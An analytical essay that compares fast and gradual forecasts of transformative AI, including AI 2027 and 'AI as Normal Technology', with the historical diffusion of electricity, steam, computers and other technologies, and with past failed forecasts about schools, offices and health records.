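# Testing forecasts of transformative AI against the historical pace of technological and institutional change

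## What do forecasts of transformative AI claim, and who disputes them?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined it in roughly those terms in 2016. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years away to many decades. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the world, but a good deal of it arises because people use the same words for different events.

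Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so evidence that a system is transformative would have to come from output, wages, laws and households rather than a laboratory test. Most forecasts, though, are about what a machine can do, and usually about when it will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. Language models drafted most of the report's text and the researchers checked it. One of the looser definitions requires only that an AI carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. The definition of strong AGI is much more demanding. It requires an AI that can do virtually everything a top human can do, including learning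 new tasks, but faster and more cheaply.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Strong AGI could arrive without one, since human researchers might reach it step by step. An intelligence explosion also doesn't guarantee transformative AI. A company could go through one privately while schools and hospitals carried on as before, at least for a time.

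Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions; steam power and electricity are the usual examples. They usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth in output. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and a third of national income goes to capital. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth (a third of 3%) and labour for about 0.7 (two-thirds of 1%), which leaves about 1.3 points of growth in total factor productivity. If AI lets the same people and machines produce more, total factor productivity should rise.

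### The arithmetic of growth

Incomes in rich countries have typically risen by roughly 2% a year. At that rate, income doubles in 35 years, so someone who lives to 80 sees it double twice. Income that grows by a fraction *g* each year is multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years, so multiplying it by *M* in *t* years takes an annual growth rate of *M*^(1/*t*) − 1. Doubling income in 15 years takes 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year. Multiplying it by ten in the same period takes 16.6% a year.

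| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Years to double | Years to multiply by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 35 | 116 |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 15 | 50 |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 7.3 | 24 |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 4.5 | 15 |
| 30% | 51 times | 2.6 | 8.8 |

China and South Korea both grew faster than 4.7% a year for decades, though largely by adopting methods that richer countries already had. No country has grown at 16.6% a year for 15 years by inventing new methods.

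Explosive growth means economic growth many times faster than today's. Some authors set the threshold at 30% a year, others at 15% or 10%. After 15 years, an economy growing at 30% would be about twelve times the size of one that started at the same size and grew at 10%. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often take "transformative" to mean a tenfold acceleration in growth. Starting from 2%, that would be 20% a year, and after 15 years the economy would be about 15 times its starting size. The growth models discussed later address whether automated research could push growth that high.

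### The fast view

The fast view is that AI will transform the economy and society within years of automating AI research. Its best-known statement is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario first published on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, so its forecast meets the definition of transformative AI.

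*AI 2027* centers on a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. The scenario tracks this speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time that experiments take to run. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times.

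Even so, the multiplier only reaches 4. The forecast attributes this to diminishing returns from extra coding labour and to bottlenecks, the necessary steps that do not speed up and so limit the whole process. The multiplier also applies only to algorithms, which the forecast estimates make up about half of current AI progress, with the other half coming from additional computing power. If that half continues at its old pace, a multiplier of 4 speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of 2.5. The forecast also does not assume that such a process can continue forever. In an example with a multiplier of 100, AI completes five to ten years' worth of ordinary research in 18 to 37 days and then runs into the same limits that human researchers would have met.

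During 2027, the scenario's AIs go from mostly doing the job of an OpenBrain research engineer to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors called this pace roughly their median guess and thought the real one might be up to about five times slower or faster.

Readers often took the title *AI 2027* for a flat prediction about that year. In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster who sees a long tail of late dates will have a median well after the mode. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario was published. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. This is a fair defence of the method,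 but it also means that a dated event in the scenario is not necessarily one its authors expected.

In the story, the US Department of Defense buys more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules delay the use of what it buys. This institutional delay hardly affects the plot, because the decisive progress happens inside one company, on systems it has chosen not to release.

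### From invention to daily life

Several steps separate the invention of a superhuman AI coder from a change in daily life. Someone has to turn the invention into a product, people and firms have to start using it, and organisations, laws and habits have to change around it. Ordinary life usually looks much different only after that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University base their argument on a similar sequence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call the stages invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan's slides of the same title give examples: large language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters.

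Diffusion is the spread of a technology through society, including the changes in organisation, law and habit that make it useful. Its speed depends on the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place or industry, and on the intensity of use, which is how much adopters use it. A firm that bought one AI licence and a firm that rebuilt its whole business around AI both count as adopters, but their intensity of use is very different.

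A forecast can be right about one link in this chain and wrong about the next. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors were already treating. A correct forecast of the tool's test scores would therefore have been a poor guide to its effect on patients.

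In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the years to 2026. According to *AI 2027*, he foresaw models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping export controls on AI chips, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". They add that his predictions about social effects mostly failed to get even the direction right, and he conceded this in a conversation with one of them. Export controls are a partial exception, since they are a government decision that he predicted correctly. Both sides accept this record, which makes it unusual evidence.

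The same confusion can make compatible forecasts seem to conflict. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society starts to change measurably. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. They also report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions, since answers to such surveys shift a great deal with phrasing. But it would be a mistake to quote either date as the year researchers expect AI to transform society.

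### The gradual view

The gradual view is that AI's effects will unfold over decades because diffusion is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold this view, give electricity and the internet as examples of "normal" technologies. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. They deny that this change will come as a sudden shock, but they do not argue that AI is unimportant or that progress is about to stall, as people sometimes assume. They offer their account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

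Their central argument is that AI improves slowly when it has to learn from real-world feedback. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated feedback, as better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each round put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is closer to driving than to chess. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI has to learn it on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Organisations must also change how they work before they benefit. The gains from electricity appeared in productivity figures nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, when owners redesigned their factories.

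They are wary of adoption figures for a related reason. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but the estimate they cite put this use at between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Those numbers are now two years old, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that an intelligence explosion would matter much less than Kokotajlo and his co-authors believe. They say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit, because the obstacles lie outside the AI systems and better designs would not remove them. This is their main disagreement with the fast view, though the two groups later wrote a joint essay on what they agree about. Whether cheap AI could get around these obstacles is a separate question.

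The blog essay *Lab vs. Life* collects replies that a believer in fast change might make to the gradual view. AI might be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to reorganize them. Or a few reckless early adopters might outcompete everyone who waits. The essay also reduces the gradual view to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep humans in charge rather than give in to temptation. The reliance on this choice is a weak spot, because Narayanan and Kapoor present their view partly as a prescription, and diffusion that is slow only because people are cautious will speed up if they become less cautious.

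*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a different kind of criticism. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow absorption is a fact about institutions and does not establish what kind of technology they are absorbing. A change could take 50 years and still be unlike any that came before. This seems correct, so the speed and size of the change need separate forecasts. Transformative AI, as defined above, could arrive as slowly as the gradual view predicts.

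### What AI systems can do in late 2026

A few years ago, much of the argument was about whether AI could do serious intellectual work at all. It is now hard to doubt that it can. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Sarma and colleagues report that the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours in December 2025. METR (May 2026), in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the current test tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Anthropic (June 2026), in "When AI builds itself", says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but nobody outside the company has checked this figure. An OpenAI model disproved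 a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites as evidence that AI can do novel work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web (October 2026), in "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", reports the company's warning that the manuscripts without such proofs could contain errors.

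None of this settles the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what follows from it. People who hold the fast view see AI that writes most of an AI company's code as an early stage of the process that *AI 2027* describes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they wrote in September 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept their position. This makes their main thesis hard to test with benchmarks. But they also made some predictions that advances in capability alone could refute. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself recursively. Even if those predictions fail, the claim that diffusion takes decades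 could still be true.

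## How long did earlier technologies take to change the economy and the home?

The historical case most often cited in this dispute is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David wanted to explain why two decades of computers had done so little for productivity. He observed that Edison's light bulb and first power stations were about as old in 1900 as the first memory chips and microprocessors were when he wrote. In 1899, electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machines. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

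### From line shafts to electric motors

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineering journals of the time to reconstruct the change. In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

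Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. They began by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and keeping the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one motor drove more than a thousand looms. This let a mill draw power from a distant river, but it changed nothing on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. When a South Carolina textile mill asked for bids in 1893, General Electric proposed 17 motors mounted on the ceiling, and the owners accepted although it was the most expensive offer. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving made little difference to total costs.

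The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. It often cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, and total motor capacity could be five to seven times as large. But owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the belts had been, light the floor properly and extend the building without stopping production. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These claims came from enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

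Engineers therefore understood the main benefit by 1901, yet unit drive became the most common system only in the 1920s. Devine inferred this date from trade debates, machine design and the supply of electricity, because nobody collected full statistics on drive systems. Adoption was slow partly because toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors. Cheap electricity from utilities also came late. Factories bought the power for only 36% of their motor capacity in 1909, but for 57% by 1919. Owners also did not want to scrap plants that still worked, which David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, consider the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

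The table below combines Devine's figures for electric power with the productivity indexes he took from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share more than doubled, but output per hour grew by only 1.1% a year. In the next decade it grew by 5.6% a year. Factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work. David and Wright estimated that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. They found that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

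Electricity was only one cause of the boom. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that expensive labour pushed firms to reorganise work at the same time as motors made it easier. They treat the boom as the result of two largely independent developments that coincided, so it's hard to say what electrification would have done alone.

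The boom was also much smaller outside the factories. Kendrick estimates that total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing over the decade but by 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field 2006) attributes 83% of the growth outside farming to manufacturing. Total factor productivity is only one part of economic growth, but 2% a year is far below 10%, the lowest threshold for explosive growth.

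### The S-shaped curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as the technology improves and people learn from earlier users, and levels off when few non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve, on which the share of adopters *t* years after the start of the count is

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *t*₀ is the moment when adoption reaches 50%, and *k* sets the speed. The odds of adoption, meaning the share of adopters divided by the share of non-adopters, grow by a constant factor of e^*k* each year. At 10% adoption the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes ln(81)/*k*, or 4.39/*k*, years, which is about 40 years if *k* is 0.11 and ten years if *k* is 0.44.

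For factory electrification, the shares for 1909 and 1929 give a *k* of about 0.12, so the climb from 10% to 90% would take about 37 years. The same curve gives a share of 52% for 1919, when the actual share was 53%.

But fitting such a curve afterwards is much easier than forecasting with it. A forecaster in 1909 would have had only the rise from about 5% to 25% over the previous decade, which gives a *k* of about 0.18. That curve predicts 68% for 1919 and 93% for 1929, but the actual figures were 53% and 78%. The forecaster would also have had to assume that adoption would eventually reach 100%, a level many technologies never reach.

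### Steam was slower

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) studied British growth from 1760 to 1910 and estimated that steam added very little to it before 1830. Steam engines did not supply as much power as water until that year, when they made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services hardly used it.

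Early steam engines were not good enough to replace water power in most places because they worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines needed much stronger boilers, and they were not profitable in textile mills until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The coal needed for a given amount of power fell from 12.5 pounds with Watt's engine to 5 pounds by the mid-19th century and 2 pounds by the early 20th.

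Even then, the direct effect on growth was modest. A horsepower of steam cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the lower price saved it about £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, the saving added about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. The calculation leaves out the railways, which grew faster and had their largest effect sooner. It also leaves out indirect effects, such as steam's role in the growth of industrial cities. Crafts thinks these effects came mainly after 1850, so counting them would make steam's contribution larger but no earlier.

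In 2003, Crafts put the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years, twice the 40 or so that electricity took. The version published a year later (Crafts 2004) dated the peak of steam's effect to about a hundred years after Watt. Estimates of such lags are rough, even when the whole history is known.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. David's *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* reports that US total factor productivity grew by 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, while businesses were buying computers.

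David argued that computers were at the stage electric motors had reached around 1900. The later record partly supports him. Output per hour in American business grew about a percentage point faster in 1995–98 than in the first half of the decade. But the faster growth faded in the mid-2000s, so it was much shorter than the long period of growth that followed electrification.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts doubts that there was much of a paradox to explain. He estimates that information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Part of the gap comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but he calculates that this part is small. He suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon. Another explanation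 is that computers are less important than electricity was. *The New Economy in Historic Perspective*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, supports this view. It traces the strong productivity growth of 1910 to 1970 to inventions of 1860 to 1900, including electricity and the internal combustion engine, and ranks computers and the internet below them.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation based on measurement. Reorganising a firm around a new technology is an investment, but national accounts mostly omit it.

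Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to reorganising production, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, which exaggerates the cost because the ten workers are building something valuable that doesn't appear in the accounts. When the new system is ready, the ten return to production and the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity then rises by 28%, from 0.9 to 1.15 units per worker. This exaggerates the gain, because part of the extra output is a return on the unrecorded investment. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

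When the three economists added the hidden investment in computer hardware and software, their estimate of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. They inferred the size of that investment from stock market values, so the correction would be too large if investors were too optimistic.

The J-curve is also hard to use for forecasting, because wasted investment causes the same initial dip. Weak productivity during a wave of spending on a new technology is therefore consistent with a later boom, but it is not evidence for one. In the factory data, output per unit of capital fell and then recovered, as a J-curve would suggest. But it had already fallen by 30% between 1879 and 1899, when factories had hardly any electric motors, so electrification cannot explain the whole decline.

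### Adoption across countries and regions

Most evidence on adoption lags comes from comparisons between countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Martí Mestieri later also studied how intensively countries used technologies, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. A claim that technology now spreads faster may therefore hold for how soon countries adopt it but not for how much they use it.

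Diffusion is slow within rich countries too. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025), Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues traced new technologies through patents, company earnings calls and job advertisements. They found that the jobs connected with a new technology start out in a few American cities, and they estimate that these jobs take around 50 years to spread fully across the country. This figure is an extrapolation, because online job advertisements have existed for much less than 50 years, but it suggests that recent technologies still spread slowly, as earlier ones did.

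### Adoption in the home

Households might be expected to adopt technologies faster than factories because they have less to reorganise. The electricity and telephone figures below come from the US Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* (1975), except for the 1899 figure, which is David's. The car and washing machine figures are estimates by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott in *The American Economy* (1976). The internet figures come from Census Bureau household surveys. The smartphone figures come from Pew Research Center surveys of adults, so they are not quite comparable with the rest.

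| Technology | Share of US households (for smartphones, of adults) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 3% in 1899, 35% in 1920, 68% in 1930, 79% in 1940 |
| Telephone | 35% in 1920, 41% in 1930, 37% in 1940, 62% in 1950 |
| Car | 26% in 1920, 60% in 1930 |
| Washing machine | 8% in 1920, 24% in 1930 |
| Internet at home | 18% in 1997, 42% in 2000, 50% in 2001, 69% in 2009 |
| Smartphone | 35% in 2011, 77% in 2016, 90% in 2023 |

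Adoption sometimes fell. Many families gave up their telephones during the Depression, and the share with one did not pass its 1930 level until the 1940s. Some technologies also depended on others, as electric washing machines did on household electricity. National averages also hide large gaps. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) notes that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after reaching cities. It also notes that most American homes did not have a computer until 20 years after the first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981.

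### Are the lags shrinking?

The household figures give some support to the popular claim that each new technology spreads faster than the last. Electricity took 21 years to go from 3% to 35% of homes, while home internet went from 18% to 42% in three years. The telephone took 30 years to go from 35% to 62%, while smartphones covered that range and more in five years.

The pattern is much weaker later in the curve. Electricity went from 53% of homes in 1925 to 68% in 1930, while home internet took eight years to go from 50% to 69%. The internet spread quickly to people who already had a computer and a telephone line, then slowed when it had to reach everyone else. The speed of the first few years is therefore a poor guide to the speed of the whole process.

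How fast a technology appears to spread also depends on the starting date. Smartphone adoption looks almost instantaneous when counted from the iPhone in 2007, but IBM sold a phone with a touchscreen and email in 1994. The internet's predecessor, ARPANET, dates from 1969. Appel and colleagues report that AI reached in two years an adoption rate that took the internet about five, a comparison that also depends on the starting dates chosen. Later technologies also benefit from existing infrastructure. A family that wanted electric light in 1910 needed a power line in the street and wires in the walls, while someone who bought a smartphone in 2011 usually already had a phone contract and lived within range of a network.

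None of these figures measures how much people used a technology, so a home with a single electric bulb counts as electrified. The factory data have the same problem. A mill that replaced its steam engine with one big motor and changed nothing else raised the electric share as much as a mill rebuilt to give each machine its own motor. This helps explain why electric motors could supply half of factory power by 1919 with so little effect on productivity.

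A better measure for computers is their share of all the services that businesses got from their equipment. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, whom David and Wright cite, estimated that computing and office machinery provided 1.5% of these services in 1979 and 18.4% in 1992. So when Solow made his remark in 1987, computers were common in American offices but still provided only a small part of the services that businesses got from equipment.

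On balance, there is good evidence that people start using new technologies sooner than they once did, but much weaker evidence that societies reorganise around them any faster. Data on how intensively different countries use new technologies suggest the opposite.

### How much a few cases can establish

Electricity alone refutes the claim that an important technology must soon raise productivity. But its history does not show that a technology with no visible effect is about to have a large one. Historians study steam and electricity because they succeeded. Finding out how often a slow start leads to a boom would also require counting the technologies that started slowly and never had much effect, and nobody has a complete list of those.

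The cases are also too few and too different to give a standard lag. Even for one technology, the results varied between countries. David and Wright compared American electrification with Britain's, which started later but went faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Countries that adopt a technology after others have worked out how to use it can skip many of the early mistakes. But the productivity gain was much smaller in Britain, where growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37. The American figure for the 1920s was more than 5%. David and Wright suspect that the United States did better partly because it had many more high-school graduates whom firms could easily train for the new factories.

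David himself warned in a longer version of the argument (David 1989) that the analogy between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken very literally. Ten years later, he and Wright found that the unit-drive motor and the computer had spread at strikingly similar rates over comparable periods. They still declined to predict that computers would continue to follow the path of electrification, because the match could be a coincidence and what came next depended on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made.

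The causes of past delays are probably a better guide to how fast a new technology will spread than the length of those delays. Factory owners waited for cheap electricity from a grid, for machines designed around motors, and for old plants to wear out. A technology that needs none of these things could spread much faster than electricity did, and one that needs new laws or years of safety testing could spread more slowly.

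## Which institutions changed more slowly than forecast, and which forecasts were too cautious?

Few forecasts of advanced AI have reached their predicted dates, so there is little direct evidence of their accuracy. Sarma and colleagues consider this lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. The nearest substitute is the record of forecasts about earlier technologies, since many of those forecasts gave dates that have now passed.

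### Schools

In July 1913 Thomas Edison, whose company sold film equipment, told the *New York Dramatic Mirror* that books would soon be obsolete in public schools and that the school system would change completely within ten years. Ten years later, pupils still learned from books. In *Teachers and Machines* (1986), a history of film, radio and television in American classrooms, Larry Cuban wrote that films were expensive, projectors broke down, and teachers often could not get the right film in the week they needed it. Most teachers used films occasionally, as a supplement.

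Radio had a similar history, though one famous forecast about it was more careful than people remember. William Levenson, who ran the Cleveland schools' radio station, wrote in 1945 that the time "may come" when a portable receiver would be as common in classrooms as the blackboard. Because he hedged and gave no date, it is unfair to call this a failed prediction.

Classroom television had its best chance of success in American Samoa, where the governor made it the centre of the school system in 1964. According to Cuban, four-fifths of pupils were soon spending between a quarter and a third of their class time watching televised lessons. But teachers and older pupils grew dissatisfied, and by the end of the 1970s television was an optional aid. Lack of equipment cannot explain the decline, because the schools had the sets, the programmes and the government's support.

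In September 1966 Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who built early teaching programs, predicted in *Scientific American* that millions of schoolchildren would have a personal tutor as well informed and responsive as Aristotle within "a few more years". Schools acquired computers slowly. American public schools had 12 pupils for every internet-connected computer in 1998 and fewer than four in 2005, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. Those computers did not provide the tutoring Suppes described, and a program that could discuss almost any school subject with a pupil reached the general public only in late 2022.

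*Disrupting Class* (2008), by Clayton Christensen, Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson, forecast that half of all American high-school courses would be online by 2019. Online courses made up about 1% of the total in 2007, and the book extended their rapid growth along an S-shaped curve. Going from 1% to 50% in 12 years requires the odds that a course is online to grow by about 47% a year. In the 2017–18 school year, only 21% of public schools offered any course entirely online, according to the National Center for Education Statistics.

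Free online university courses also fell short of what their founders expected. Sebastian Thrun, who founded the online-course company Udacity, told *Wired* in 2012 that only ten institutions would provide higher education in 50 years. That forecast is not due until 2062, but the early results were poor. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) reported that about 3% of participants in Harvard's and MIT's online courses completed them in 2017–18, a lower share than in earlier years.

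The forecasters mostly thought of schools as a way to deliver lessons. Schools also keep children at tasks they would not choose, look after them while their parents work, and award qualifications that employers recognise. A better way to deliver lessons does not replace these services.

### The paperless office and working from home

In a June 1975 *BusinessWeek* article on the office of the future, George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, correctly predicted that by 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and would use them to call up documents and read his mail. He said he did not know how much printed paper he would want. Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little was bolder in the same article, and thought that business use of paper for records and letters should be declining by 1980 and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990.

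Worldwide use of office paper instead more than doubled between 1980 and 2000, and American offices began to use less only after that, *The Economist* reported in 2008. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper explained why in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2001). Email and the web gave people many more documents, and cheap printers let them print the ones they wanted to read closely. Paper was easier to mark up, spread across a desk and hand to a colleague. In the organisations they studied, introducing email raised paper use by about 40% on average. Offices bought the machines Giuliano expected, but his forecast about paper was roughly 20 years early.

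Forecasts of working from home assumed that people would stop commuting once they could do their jobs through a telephone line. Alvin Toffler described an "electronic cottage" in *The Third Wave* (1980) but didn't say when most people would work in one. In *Transportation Implications of Telecommuting* (1993), the US Department of Transportation estimated that the country had about 2 million telecommuters in 1992 and projected 7.5 to 15 million by 2002. In May 2001, a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey found about 3.4 million employees with a formal arrangement to be paid for work at home. Many more took work home without extra pay, so a looser definition of telecommuting would make the forecast more accurate.

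By 2019, most office workers had broadband and video calls, but only 5.7% of American workers usually worked from home, according to the Census Bureau. Managers had little evidence about how working from home would affect output, and few wanted to test it. One exception was Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency, where call-centre staff randomly chosen to work from home did 13% more work, according to *Does Working from Home Work?* (Bloom et al., 2015). Few other firms followed its example until the pandemic forced them to. The Census Bureau's figure was still 13.8% in 2023, after most restrictions had ended. Technology had therefore not been the main obstacle for some years before 2020.

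### Electronic health records

In 1991 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine called for computer-based patient records to become standard within a decade. That did not happen, and in April 2004 President George W. Bush set the goal again, for 2014. Progress was slow at first, and in 2008 only about 9% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic record system, by the federal government's count. Hospitals and doctors had to pay for the systems and lost working time while staff learned to use them, but much of the saving went to insurers and patients.

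In 2009 Congress began paying doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records. The programme eventually gave them more than $35 billion, and it also penalised those who did not take part. By 2014 about three-quarters of hospitals had a basic system, and more than four-fifths of office-based doctors used some kind of electronic record. If Bush's goal had been only for most patients to have an electronic record, it would have come close to being met.

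But he also wanted records that could follow patients from one doctor to another. In 2014 only 23% of hospitals could find, send, receive and use records from outside their own organisation. That share reached 70% in 2023, but many of those hospitals did not do all four routinely. Software companies had sold systems that did not work together, and hospitals had little reason to make it easy for patients to switch to a competitor.

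In 2005 a RAND team led by Richard Hillestad estimated that widespread adoption of electronic medical records could save more than $81 billion a year. Eight years later, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, also of RAND, acknowledged that the savings had not appeared. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and the failure of hospitals and clinics to reorganise care. Subsidies had sped up the purchase of these systems much more than the reorganisation of care.

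### Radiology after 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He then added that it might take ten years, which would be November 2026, but people who quote him usually leave this out.

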